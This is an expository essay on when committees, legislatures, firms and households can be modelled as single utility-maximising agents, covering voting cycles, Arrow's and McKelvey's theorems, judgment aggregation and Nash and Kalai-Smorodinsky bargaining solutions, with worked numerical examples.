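# Committees, Legislatures and Other Groups as Decision-Makers: Bargaining, Voting and the Limits of the Single-Agent Model

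## What it means to treat a group as one decision-maker

In committees, legislatures, company boards and households, several members with their own preferences must settle on one course of action. Groups of AI systems that work together face the same task, and a single AI system that serves several people faces a version of it. In everyday speech and much of social science, people describe such a group as if it were one agent, as in "the government wants a treaty" or "the firm prefers to wait." This description is short and often accurate enough, but it leaves out the members' disagreements and the procedure for settling them. When members disagree, changing the procedure alone can change the outcome.

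### The unified agent

A unified agent is a decision-maker whose choices can all be described as maximising one fixed utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. Its preferences must therefore be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z.

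Most decisions involve uncertainty, and for these decision theorists use expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) × U(o)

The sum runover the outcomes o; P_a(o) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, an expected utility of 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utilities must therefore contain more information than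 a ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness and transitivity, then some utility function represents those preferences. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale.

That free choice of zero and unit is harmless for one person but an obstacle for a group. Alice's preferences fix her scale and Bob's fix his, but no preference links the two scales, so Alice's 10 need not equal Bob's 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to grades, where an A in differential equations need not equal an A in basket weaving. Adding up members' utilities therefore requires a common scale from elsewhere, and money is the usual candidate.

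A group does not need a mind to be treated as one decision-maker. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes a purely behavioural view. A group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. On this view, the single-agent model is a tool for prediction, and the question is where it predicts well.

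### Why analysts use the assumption

When Soviet missiles appeared in Cuba in 1962, analysts tried to work out what the Soviet Union hoped to gain by checking possible goals against its conduct. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists at the RAND Corporation, considered whether Moscow was merely probing American intentions. They rejected the idea because the Soviets were installing intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones, even though the intermediate-range missiles were more expensive and more visible. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, pointed out that such reasoning assumes the nation has one set of goals ("the equivalent of a single utility function"), one list of alternatives and one estimate of what would follow from each.

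Allison called the assumption "a productive shorthand" because it turns the activity of thousands of officials into something an analyst can handle. But he objected that it hides who makes policy, which is a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors. He compared the analyst to someone who sees chess moves on a screen but not the hands that make them, and who would naturally guess that a single player is trying to win. If several players with separate aims instead share power over the pieces and bargain over each move, black might lose a knight for no comparable gain, because the move that cost the knight left one player's rook as the main defender of that side of the board.

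Allison's own alternatives to the single-agent model, one based on organisational routines and one on bargaining among officials, have fared worse than his criticism of it. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all his models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation, so rejecting the single-agent model does not by itself provide a working replacement.

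Textbook economics treats the firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit, much as foreign policy analysis treats the nation. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, objected that this makes the firm a black box. "The firm is not an individual", they wrote, but a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts, through which people with conflicting objectives reach some balance. In their view, a firm's behaviour is an outcome like that of the wheat market, which nobody describes as a person with intentions. They analysed the relation between a principal, who may be a person or a body, and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf but has different interests. Both sides spend money to keep the agent in line, but some divergence usually remains.

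Half a century later, the black box is still widely used. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) find it across business strategy research, from models of competition to models of how firms search for better products, and say that researchers use it because it keeps theories simple. Organisational economists model conflict inside the firm, but they seldom derive from it a single function that others could use in a model of competition, so researchers who need one return to treating the firm as a single actor. Marketing researchers who study families and purchasing committees have instead assumed that the group's utility is an average of the members' utilities, sometimes with extra weight for the parents. Csaszar and Eklund object that nobody has shown which actual way of deciding, if any, would produce an average.

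### A committee of three

The following example, which later sections also use, illustrates the difficulty. Members A, B and C must choose among three plans. If no plan passes, each gets the fallback, also called the status quo, the reversion point or the disagreement point. The numbers are payoffs in, say, thousands of dollars, and a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

| Option | A | B | C | Total |
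|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan W | −2 | −1 | 15 | 12 |
| Plan M | 5 | 4 | −6 | 3 |
| Plan K | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

A unified agent that adds up the payoffs picks W, which has the largest total and is efficient in that sense. Only K is a Pareto improvement on the fallback, meaning that it makes at least one member better off and none worse off. W is not, because A and B both lose money under it.

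The two standards are easy to confuse because economists use the word "efficient" for both. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is available. W, M and K are all Pareto-optimal, because every move from one plan to another hurts somebody. Going from K to W, for instance, raises the total by 5, but it gives C another 12 while taking 4 from A and 3 from B. The plan with the largest total is always Pareto-optimal, but it may not make everyone better off than they were at the start.

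If the committee votes by majority rule, an option wins when more than half the members prefer it, which here means two of the three. A and B both prefer M to W, to K and to the fallback of doing nothing, so M wins every head-to-head vote by two to one, which makes it a Condorcet winner. W has the highest total but loses every head-to-head vote, even against the fallback, because each member gets one vote whether they stand to gain 15, like C, or lose 2, like A.

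Under unanimity, a plan replaces the fallback only if every member consents. A and B refuse W, and C refuses M, so only K passes. The three ways of deciding therefore lead to three different plans, even though the payoffs are the same.

Adding up the numbers is also the only one of these methods that depends on the common scale. If the numbers were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities with no common scale across members, we could divide all of C's numbers by five without changing the preferences they represent. The totals would then be 0 for W, 7.8 for M and 4.6 for K, and the unified agent would switch from W to M. The votes would stay the same because no member's ranking would change.

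### What a model of a group has to include

To predict what this committee does, an analyst needs to know not only the payoffs but also who the members are and what they prefer, what rule turns their votes into a decision, who may make proposals, and what happens if no proposal passes.

A group's decision rule affects the tastes it appears to have, as Csaszar and Eklund show. In their model, members vote yes or no on projects with some error, so each member's utility for a project determines their probability of voting yes. The rule combines these probabilities. If two members each approve with probability 50 per cent, the group approves 25 per cent of the time when both must agree and 75 per cent of the time when one approval is enough. Csaszar and Eklund then use the group's probability of approval to derive the utility function of a single person who would vote the same way. Under unanimity,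 this function roughly follows the less keen member at each point, and it drops below both when both dislike the project. When one approval is enough, it roughly follows the keener member, so neither rule produces an average of the two members' utility functions.

The decision rule can greatly change how a group treats risk. In Csaszar and Eklund's example, the two members' utilities for a gain of x are 5 + x and −5 + 3x. Both are straight lines, so each member alone would value an even bet between winning 10 and losing 10 at zero. If both must approve, the pair treats the same bet as equivalent to a sure loss of 2.5. If either can approve, the pair treats it as equivalent to a sure gain of 4.4. A board can therefore be cautious even if none of its members are. The example is also a reason not to reject the single-agent model entirely, since each group in this setting does have a utility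 function. But the function changes with the rule, so an outsider who fitted it under one rule would mispredict the group under another.

In the committee of three, majority voting ranks M first, then K, then the fallback, then W. This ranking is complete and transitive, and A and B both hold it. Other payoffs can produce a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Requiring unanimity leaves the ranking incomplete. The three members agree that K is better than the fallback, but they do not agree on any ranking of W, M and K against one another.

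The fallback fills those gaps. If W is already in force when the committee meets, C blocks any change and W stays; if M is in force, A and B keep it. So under unanimity the committee can end at any of the three plans, depending on where it began, whereas a unified agent with the same four options would pick the same one from any starting point. Political scientists express this with the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition with the power to decide would replace. The core contains W, M and K under unanimity but only M under majority rule. Banks and Duggan, in *A General Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, allow the fallback, or status quo, to be any policy, and they contrast this with bargaining models that assume it is bad for every legislator.

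Proposal rights matter even when a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose the committee decides by majority rule, but only C may make a proposal, and the committee votes on it once, against the fallback. C would like W, but it would fail, so C proposes K rather than M, and K passes. If only A or only B could propose, the result would be M. The member who decides what goes to a vote, or in what order, is called the agenda setter.

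All these predictions assume that members vote for what they prefer. But members may vote strategically, misstating their preferences to get a better final outcome. They may also trade votes (logrolling), supporting a colleague's measure in return for support on their own.

A group's decision is therefore poor evidence of what its members prefer. A and B like M best and C likes W best, but an observer who saw a unanimous vote for K might well conclude that K was the members' favourite. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, argue more generally that a group's preferences may bear little or no similarity to those of any member, whatever the method of aggregation.

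### When the shortcut is harmless

If A, B and C shared a goal and ranked the plans alike, majority rule, unanimity and a single chairman would all lead to the same plan. Members who share a goal still need to coordinate when they act separately. For example, two people might each get 10 if both go to the station, 5 if both go to the harbour and nothing otherwise. They can both end up at the harbour, because each does best by going where the other goes. Jørgensen and colleagues accordingly find that some sets of agents amount to one agent under another notion of rationality, but not when each simply plays a best response to the others.

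The single-agent model also works when the same member effectively dictates every decision. If C always decides alone, the committee chooses W every time, as C's utility function predicts. The model fails if the three members draw lots for the power to decide, because the committee then chooses M two times in three and W one time in three, and no fixed ranking of the plans accounts for that pattern.

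Enforceable side payments can also make a group act as one decision-maker, provided that members have good information about one another's payoffs. Under W, C could pay A and B enough out of its 15 to leave all three better off than under K, so W would pass even if the vote had to be unanimous. An outsider could then predict the plan from the totals alone, but not how the members would divide the gain.

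Jørgensen and colleagues tested some of this numerically. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their own country should pollute but care about pollution worldwide. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and asked whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels. They compared its predictions with a forecast that nothing would change.

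The single-agent model cut the error by 95.0 per cent where citizens reported their valuations and paid a charge for the effect of their reports on others (the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme). It cut the error by 88.6 per cent where each country adopted the level preferred by its median member, but did 9.3 per cent worse than the forecast of no change where a randomly chosen citizen decided. The simulation is a proof of concept, and every citizen's utility has the same simple mathematical form, which must help the model, so the percentages are of little use for judging real countries. The difference between the rules is more informative, because it shows that whether the same kind of population looks like an agent depends on the rule it uses.

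Economists have studied the shared-goals condition most closely for consumers, whose combined spending they often attribute to one "representative" individual. The classic version of this approach, described in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2011), requires that moving a dollar from one member to another leave the group's total demand for every good unchanged. Each member must therefore spend an extra dollar in the same way at every level of income, and in the same way as everyone else. Household spending data contradict both requirements. Later versions of the theory allow more realistic individual spending, but only if the members have similar preferences. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, likewise find that a representative agent whose preferences are a weighted average of the population's exists only under strong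 restrictions on individual utility functions.

Even a single-agent model that predicts a group's behavior perfectly can be wrong about what is good for the group. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes Michael Jerison's example of two consumers who receive fixed shares of total income. Their combined purchases always match those of a single fictitious consumer, but this representative consumer prefers situation a to situation b, while both real consumers prefer b to a. A government that relied on the representative's preferences would choose a over b and leave both real consumers worse off.

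Theory and evidence both bear on how often real groups come close enough to meeting these conditions. The next sections cover the theory first, then laboratory committees, then the records of legislatures, central banks, firms and households, then experiments with language models, and finally AI systems that serve several people at once.

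## What theorems show about the preferences of a group

In the committee of three, majority voting ranked the plans consistently because A and B held the same ranking. Suppose the same members now consider plans X, Y and Z, and each would gain $3,000 from their first choice, $2,000 from their second and $1,000 from their third.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
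| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

Suppose that in a committee of three, members A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking is complete and transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A utility function for the committee would have to give X a higher number than Y, Y a higher number than Z, and Z a higher number than X, which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

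Because of the cycle, the result depends on the order of voting. If the committee first chooses between two plans and then between the winner and the third plan, the third plan always wins. For example, if the first vote is between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z.

A cycle can also cost money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic whose preferences among three job contracts run in a circle. The academic pays a dean for each exchange and ends up with the first contract again, 60 dollars poorer. An outsider could do the same to the committee by charging each member 100 dollars whenever it changes plans. Starting from X, B and C vote to switch to Z, since each gains 1,000 dollars and pays 100. A and B then vote for Y on the same terms, and A and C vote for X. The committee is back at X, and each member has paid 300 dollars. Members who foresaw the whole series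 could stop it, but at least one would have to vote against a change that brings an immediate gain.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a bad procedure. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any procedure could do better. He considered every method that takes the members' rankings and returns a ranking for the group. He left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Arrow then set five conditions:

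- The procedure must work for every combination of rankings that the members might hold. With three members and three options there are 2,197 combinations, counting rankings with ties.
- The result must always be a complete and transitive ranking, though it may contain ties.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so must the group.
- No member may be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
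- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. This condition has the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, always produces a ranking but fails the fifth. In the cycle above, X, Y and Z get 3 points each. Now suppose the rankings change to Y, X, Z for A; Z, X, Y for B; and Y, Z, X for C. A still prefers X to Z, and B and C still prefer Z to X. But Z now has 3 points and X has 2, so the group has gone from a tie between them to preferring Z.

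The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reject one of the conditions, and independence is the most doubtful. Gerry Mackie pointed out that in the American presidential election of 2000, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. James Buchanan objected to the second condition because it demands from a group the consistency that people expect from a person. Arrow answered that without transitivity, a group's choice depends on the path it takes to get there, as with X, Y and Z.

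The theorem applies only to procedures that work from rankings. If members' payoffs share a common scale, they can still be added up, but most voting rules do not collect the information this requires.

### When the options lie on one line

Some combinations of rankings never occur in practice, because the members all judge the options by the same quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear ranks it hot, warm, cold; Mama bear ranks it cold, warm, hot; and Baby bear ranks it warm, hot, cold. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that temperature in either direction.

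Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of members have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always gives a complete and transitive ranking, with the median member's favourite at the top. A proposal for hotter porridge loses to that favourite because the median member and everyone who wants it cooler vote against it, and they form a majority. A proposal for colder porridge loses for the same reason. The bears therefore choose warm porridge, Baby bear's favourite, and the family's full ranking is the same as Baby bear's.

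Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings of X, Y and Z in the cycle are not single-peaked along any line. On any line, one plan lies between the other two, and a member with single-peaked preferences never ranks that middle plan last, but in the cycle each plan is some member's last choice.

The single-agent model is right for such a committee, because an analyst can treat the committee as if it were its median member. But that agent changes if a new member moves the median.

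### Two dimensions and McKelvey's theorem

Most policies involve more than one quantity. Suppose A, B and C must decide how much to change the budgets for roads and schools, in millions of dollars. A wants to leave both alone, so A's ideal point is (0, 0). B wants 4 more for roads, (4, 0), and C wants 3 more for schools, (0, 3). Each member prefers policies closer to his or her ideal point and is indifferent among policies on the same circle centered on it.

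Each member's circle is drawn through the current policy, and the member prefers everything inside it to that policy. Where two circles overlap, two members want the same change and can pass it. The circles around A and B fail to overlap only when the current policy lies on the straight line between their ideal points. For no pair to agree to replace it, a policy would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle at once, and no point does. Every policy therefore loses to some other, and the core is empty. If the three ideal points lay on one line, no pair would agree to replace the middle one, which is Black's result.

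In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that if no policy is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, however extreme. The table shows such a chain for the roads and schools committee, with each member's distance from the policy in force.

| Policy (roads, schools) | Votes in favour | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
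|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1) | | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| (2, 2.4) | B, C | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.09 |
| (2, −2.3) | A, B | 3.05 | 3.05 | 5.66 |
| (5.6, 2.5) | B, C | 6.13 | 2.97 | 5.62 |
| (−5.5, 2.5) | A, C | 6.04 | 9.82 | 5.52 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and everyone who votes for it gets a policy closer to what they want. But after four votes the committee has cut the roads budget by 5.5 million, which nobody wanted, and all three members are further from their ideal points than when they started. A fifth vote could unanimously restore the first policy.

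McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to members whose indifference curves need not be circles, so long as their preferences are continuous and no two members' preferences coincide locally. The chain can again end at a policy that every member likes less than some other policy.

The theorem shows that such a chain exists, but someone who knows all the ideal points still has to find it. The members must also vote sincerely for gains as small as the 0.07 that A and B get from the second vote, and the chain may need very many votes.

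### Why it is hard to move away from the centre

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that the number of votes the chain needs depends on how the ideal points are arranged. The paper uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. The lines almost never all meet at one point, but they may come close. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. Its centre is a two-dimensional version of the median, and its radius r measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten policy.

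In the roads and schools committee, the three sides of the triangle are median lines. The yolk is the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides, with its centre at (1, 1) and a radius of 1.

If r is zero, a majority always prefers whichever of two policies is closer to the centre. The committee then votes exactly like a single person whose ideal point is the centre. If r is larger, the majority can disagree with this imaginary person, but only when the two policies' distances from the centre differ by 2r or less.

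One vote can therefore move policy outwards by at most 2r, and k votes by at most 2kr. The four votes in the table could have moved policy no more than 8 from the centre, and they moved it 6.7. Reaching a policy at a distance of 100 would take at least 50 votes, and the proposals would have to alternate between opposite sides of the centre, moving farther out each time. But one vote can bring policy back to the centre from anywhere more than 2r away, and two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre than the current policy.

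Ordinary rules make it even harder to move policy away from the centre. Feld and colleagues consider a group with a yolk of radius 1 and a rule against proposals more than 6 units from the current policy. One vote can move policy outwards by at most 0.58 units when the current policy is 10 units from the centre, and by at most 0.20 when it is 30 units away. Without the rule, the limit would be 2 units in both cases.

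This is more reassuring when the yolk is small. In a committee of three it can fill much of the triangle, so three-member examples like the one above exaggerate the disorder. Feld and colleagues expect that in larger groups the yolk is small compared with the spread of opinion, and that it probably shrinks as members join. Their proofs assume circular indifference curves, though they believe the general conclusion holds more widely. If they are right, an analyst who treats a large assembly as one agent with its ideal point at the centre will usually make only small errors, unless someone can put through a long series of proposals.

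### Unanimity produces gaps instead of cycles

In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each vote passes because two members can overrule the third. Requiring unanimity removes the cycle because nobody can be overruled, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked, as happened with W, M and K.

The AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as an example. John and David share a pizza. From time to time someone offers to replace it with a different one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Their utilities are as follows:

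| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. The pair keeps whichever it has, so its preferences between the two are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. A utility function that treated every such gap as a tie would give mushroom the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same utility as pepperoni, since the pair also refuses to swap those two in either direction. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same utility, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

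The outsider who charged the committee for its changes of plan could not do the same to John and David. They accept a swap only if it makes both of them better off, even after any fee, so no series of swaps can bring them back to an earlier pizza with less money. Wentworth had concluded four years earlier that a group can be impossible to exploit without maximising any utility function. He also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be viewed as a committee of this kind.

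Relaxing Arrow's second condition also leads to vetoes. Suppose the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, so that a refusal to swap can count as a tie. Allan Gibbard showed that, under Arrow's other conditions, some set of members must then decide for the group whenever they all agree, and each of them can block any strict group preference that goes against their own. In the pizza committee, that set consists of both members.

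Wentworth and Lorell now reject the earlier conclusion, because John and David can miss trades that would benefit both on average. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With vetoes they refuse both offers, and average utility is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they agree that John gives up his veto in the first case and David gives up his in the second, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. This contract also completes the pair's preferences, which from best to worst are now sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If one offer is more common than the other, they can use a lottery to decide whether each veto lapses, with the odds set so that both still gain. Wentworth and Lorell infer that members with vetoes have a reason to turn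 themselves into a single utility maximiser. They acknowledge that the contract may fail if the two have different beliefs about which offers will come.

Petersen (2023) replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a decision-maker can avoid such losses and keep the gaps. The decision-maker compares whole plans instead of judging each offer separately, rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and may follow any of the rest. Petersen proves that someone who chooses this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Following one of the remaining plans does not show a preference for it over the others. For example, a mule that cannot compare hay with water may walk towards the hay without preferring it. Thornley (2023) adds in *there are no coherence theorems* that arguments from exploitation always rest on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions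 are not theorems.

John and David would do well to follow either piece of advice, since a plan to accept both offers is better for each of them than a plan to refuse both. It is still disputed whether following the advice gives the pair a utility function. It does if they sign a contract that settles every comparison. If they only choose one of several acceptable plans, an observer who knows both men's utilities still cannot predict which plan they will follow.

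### Judgments that contradict one another

A unified agent needs consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences, because expected utility depends on probabilities. Majority voting can produce inconsistent beliefs too. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

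| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The court will hold the defendant liable if it votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method, including majority voting, can accept every consistent set of opinions its members might hold, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments.

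*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the analysis from yes-or-no questions to quantities. In the paper's example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
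| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's productivity figure times their workforce figure equals their GDP figure, but this doesn't hold for the panel's combined figures. Multiplying the median productivity by the median workforce gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, and multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion.

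Dietrich and List prove that no better formula would remove the problem wherever three or more questions constrain one another in this way, because no method can meet all six of their requirements. The method must let each member hold any consistent opinions, give consistent answers, treat members equally and, when the group splits between two sets of judgments, favour neither set in advance. Its answer to each question must also depend only on opinions about that question, and must stay the same if another member comes to agree with it.

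The last two requirements are the easiest to give up, but a method that lacks either one gives members opportunities to manipulate the result. Suppose three experts believe a quantity is 10, 20 and 30, and the panel takes the average, 20. The third expert can raise the average to 30 by reporting 60. Under the median rule, the same exaggeration has no effect because the middle estimate is still 20. The median rule protects against manipulation but can give inconsistent answers. Dietrich and List prove that no method that meets the first four requirements avoids both problems.

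Dietrich and List begin their discussion of accuracy with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The median of about 800 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List show when to expect such accuracy. Suppose that members judge independently and are equally reliable, and that each has a less than even chance of guessing too low and a less than even chance of guessing too high. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and the probability that it is exactly right approaches 1. For yes-or-no questions, this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member is right with probability 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right with probability 0.648, and larger groups do better.

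Dietrich and List acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic, because members often share evidence that may mislead them all. In a second theorem, they assume only that members tend to be competent, meaning that misleading situations can occur but are no more likely than equally helpful ones. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy normally doesn't approach certainty, because adding members does not correct an error that the shared evidence supports.

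Dietrich and List rate the median fairly highly because it does well on two of their three tests, resistance to manipulation and accuracy. Unlike the average, it barely changes in response to one absurd guess and works for grades such as A, B and C. It is also the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

The median rule can produce inconsistent judgments, but in some groups it does not. If one member holds the middle position on every question, the rule adopts that member's judgments, which are consistent. This restriction on opinions resembles Black's restriction on preferences, which avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. The panel of experts does not meet the condition, because Expert 3 holds the middle position on productivity and the workforce but Expert 1 holds it on GDP.

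Otherwise, a group can take the median on some questions and calculate the rest. If the panel takes the medians for productivity and the workforce, it gets a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If it takes the medians for GDP and the workforce instead, GDP is 2,900 billion and productivity is about 111,500 euros per worker, rather than the median of 106,000. When no question is clearly more basic than the others, as in a model of the economy or the climate, the group's beliefs depend on which questions it answers first.

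## What bargaining theory predicts about compromise

A vote can bind members who object to the decision, but in a negotiation nothing changes until everyone involved accepts a deal, so each member can hold out for better terms. Bargaining theory is an attempt to predict which deal they will reach, based on how they rank the possible deals and how strongly they prefer one to another. Some versions do this without comparing one member's utility with another's.

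### The bargaining problem

The standard form of the problem is from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes it as a set of payoffs that two people could reach by agreement, together with the payoffs they get under the fallback. The two people can also agree on a lottery between deals, such as a coin toss. Because the payoffs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, each person's payoff from a lottery is the average of their payoffs from the deals, weighted by their probabilities. The set of feasible payoffs is therefore convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

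Nash assumed that the agreement meets four conditions:

- No available deal would be a Pareto improvement on it.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale makes no difference to the deal they reach.
- If the two would choose a deal from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it, provided that the fallback stays the same.

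The last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but Nash's is about what happens when some options disappear, while Arrow's is about what happens when members change their rankings.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. The two people choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

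Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities from the fallback. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution.

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and chooses units so that each person gains exactly 1 from it. No feasible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a deal with the first one would raise the product above 1. If the two people could choose any gains that add up to 2 or less, their positions would be symmetric, so they would gain 1 each. The deals actually available are a smaller set that still contains this one, so they choose it there too.

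Roth proved that the first condition, efficiency, can be replaced by a requirement that the agreement leave both people better off than the fallback. Efficiency then follows from this requirement and the other conditions.

These conditions would suit a fair arbitrator as well as two hard bargainers, so they are weak evidence about what bargainers do. Models in which two people take turns making offers give better support for the Nash solution. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise among agents who cannot communicate, notes that the outcome of such a model approaches the Nash solution as the risk of talks breaking down after each refusal approaches zero.

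### Three ways to share a pie

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, considers two people who divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first is risk-neutral and values a share x at x. The second is risk-averse and values a share y at √y. The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives the risk-neutral person 0.667 of the pie and the other 0.333.

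The risk-averse person does worse because they would accept less to avoid a gamble. A coin toss for the whole pie has an expected utility of 0.5 for them, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the pie. The risk-neutral person would want a guaranteed half to give up the same coin toss.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain while the other gets no less than the fallback. In the example, each person could get at most the whole pie, which is worth 1 to either of them, so the rule sets x equal to √(1 − x), and the risk-neutral person gets 0.618. The egalitarian solution, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible, gives the same division here.

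The table shows the risk-neutral person's share under each rule, first in the original problem and then after two changes.

| Rule | Original problem | Other person's utility is 2√y | Nobody may give the risk-neutral person more than 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.497 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.618 |

Doubling the second person's utilities only changes the units, but it moves the egalitarian division because that rule compares the two people's gains directly. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, therefore base egalitarian solutions on utilities that can be compared between people. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not depend on the units, though Garrido-Merchán mistakenly writes that it does. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining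 solutions*, lists independence of units among the conditions that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions meet.

The limit of 0.7 rules out only divisions that no rule had selected, but it still changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky division because it lowers the most the risk-neutral person could hope for. This change violates Nash's fourth condition, though it may be realistic if people's demands depend on their hopes.

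In exchange, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a property called monotonicity. Suppose two people can choose deals worth (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or a lottery among them, and get nothing if they disagree. Both solutions give them 75 each. A new deal worth (100, 70) then becomes available. The Nash solution switches to it, since 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second person loses 5 even though all the earlier options are still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person 76.9, so neither loses.

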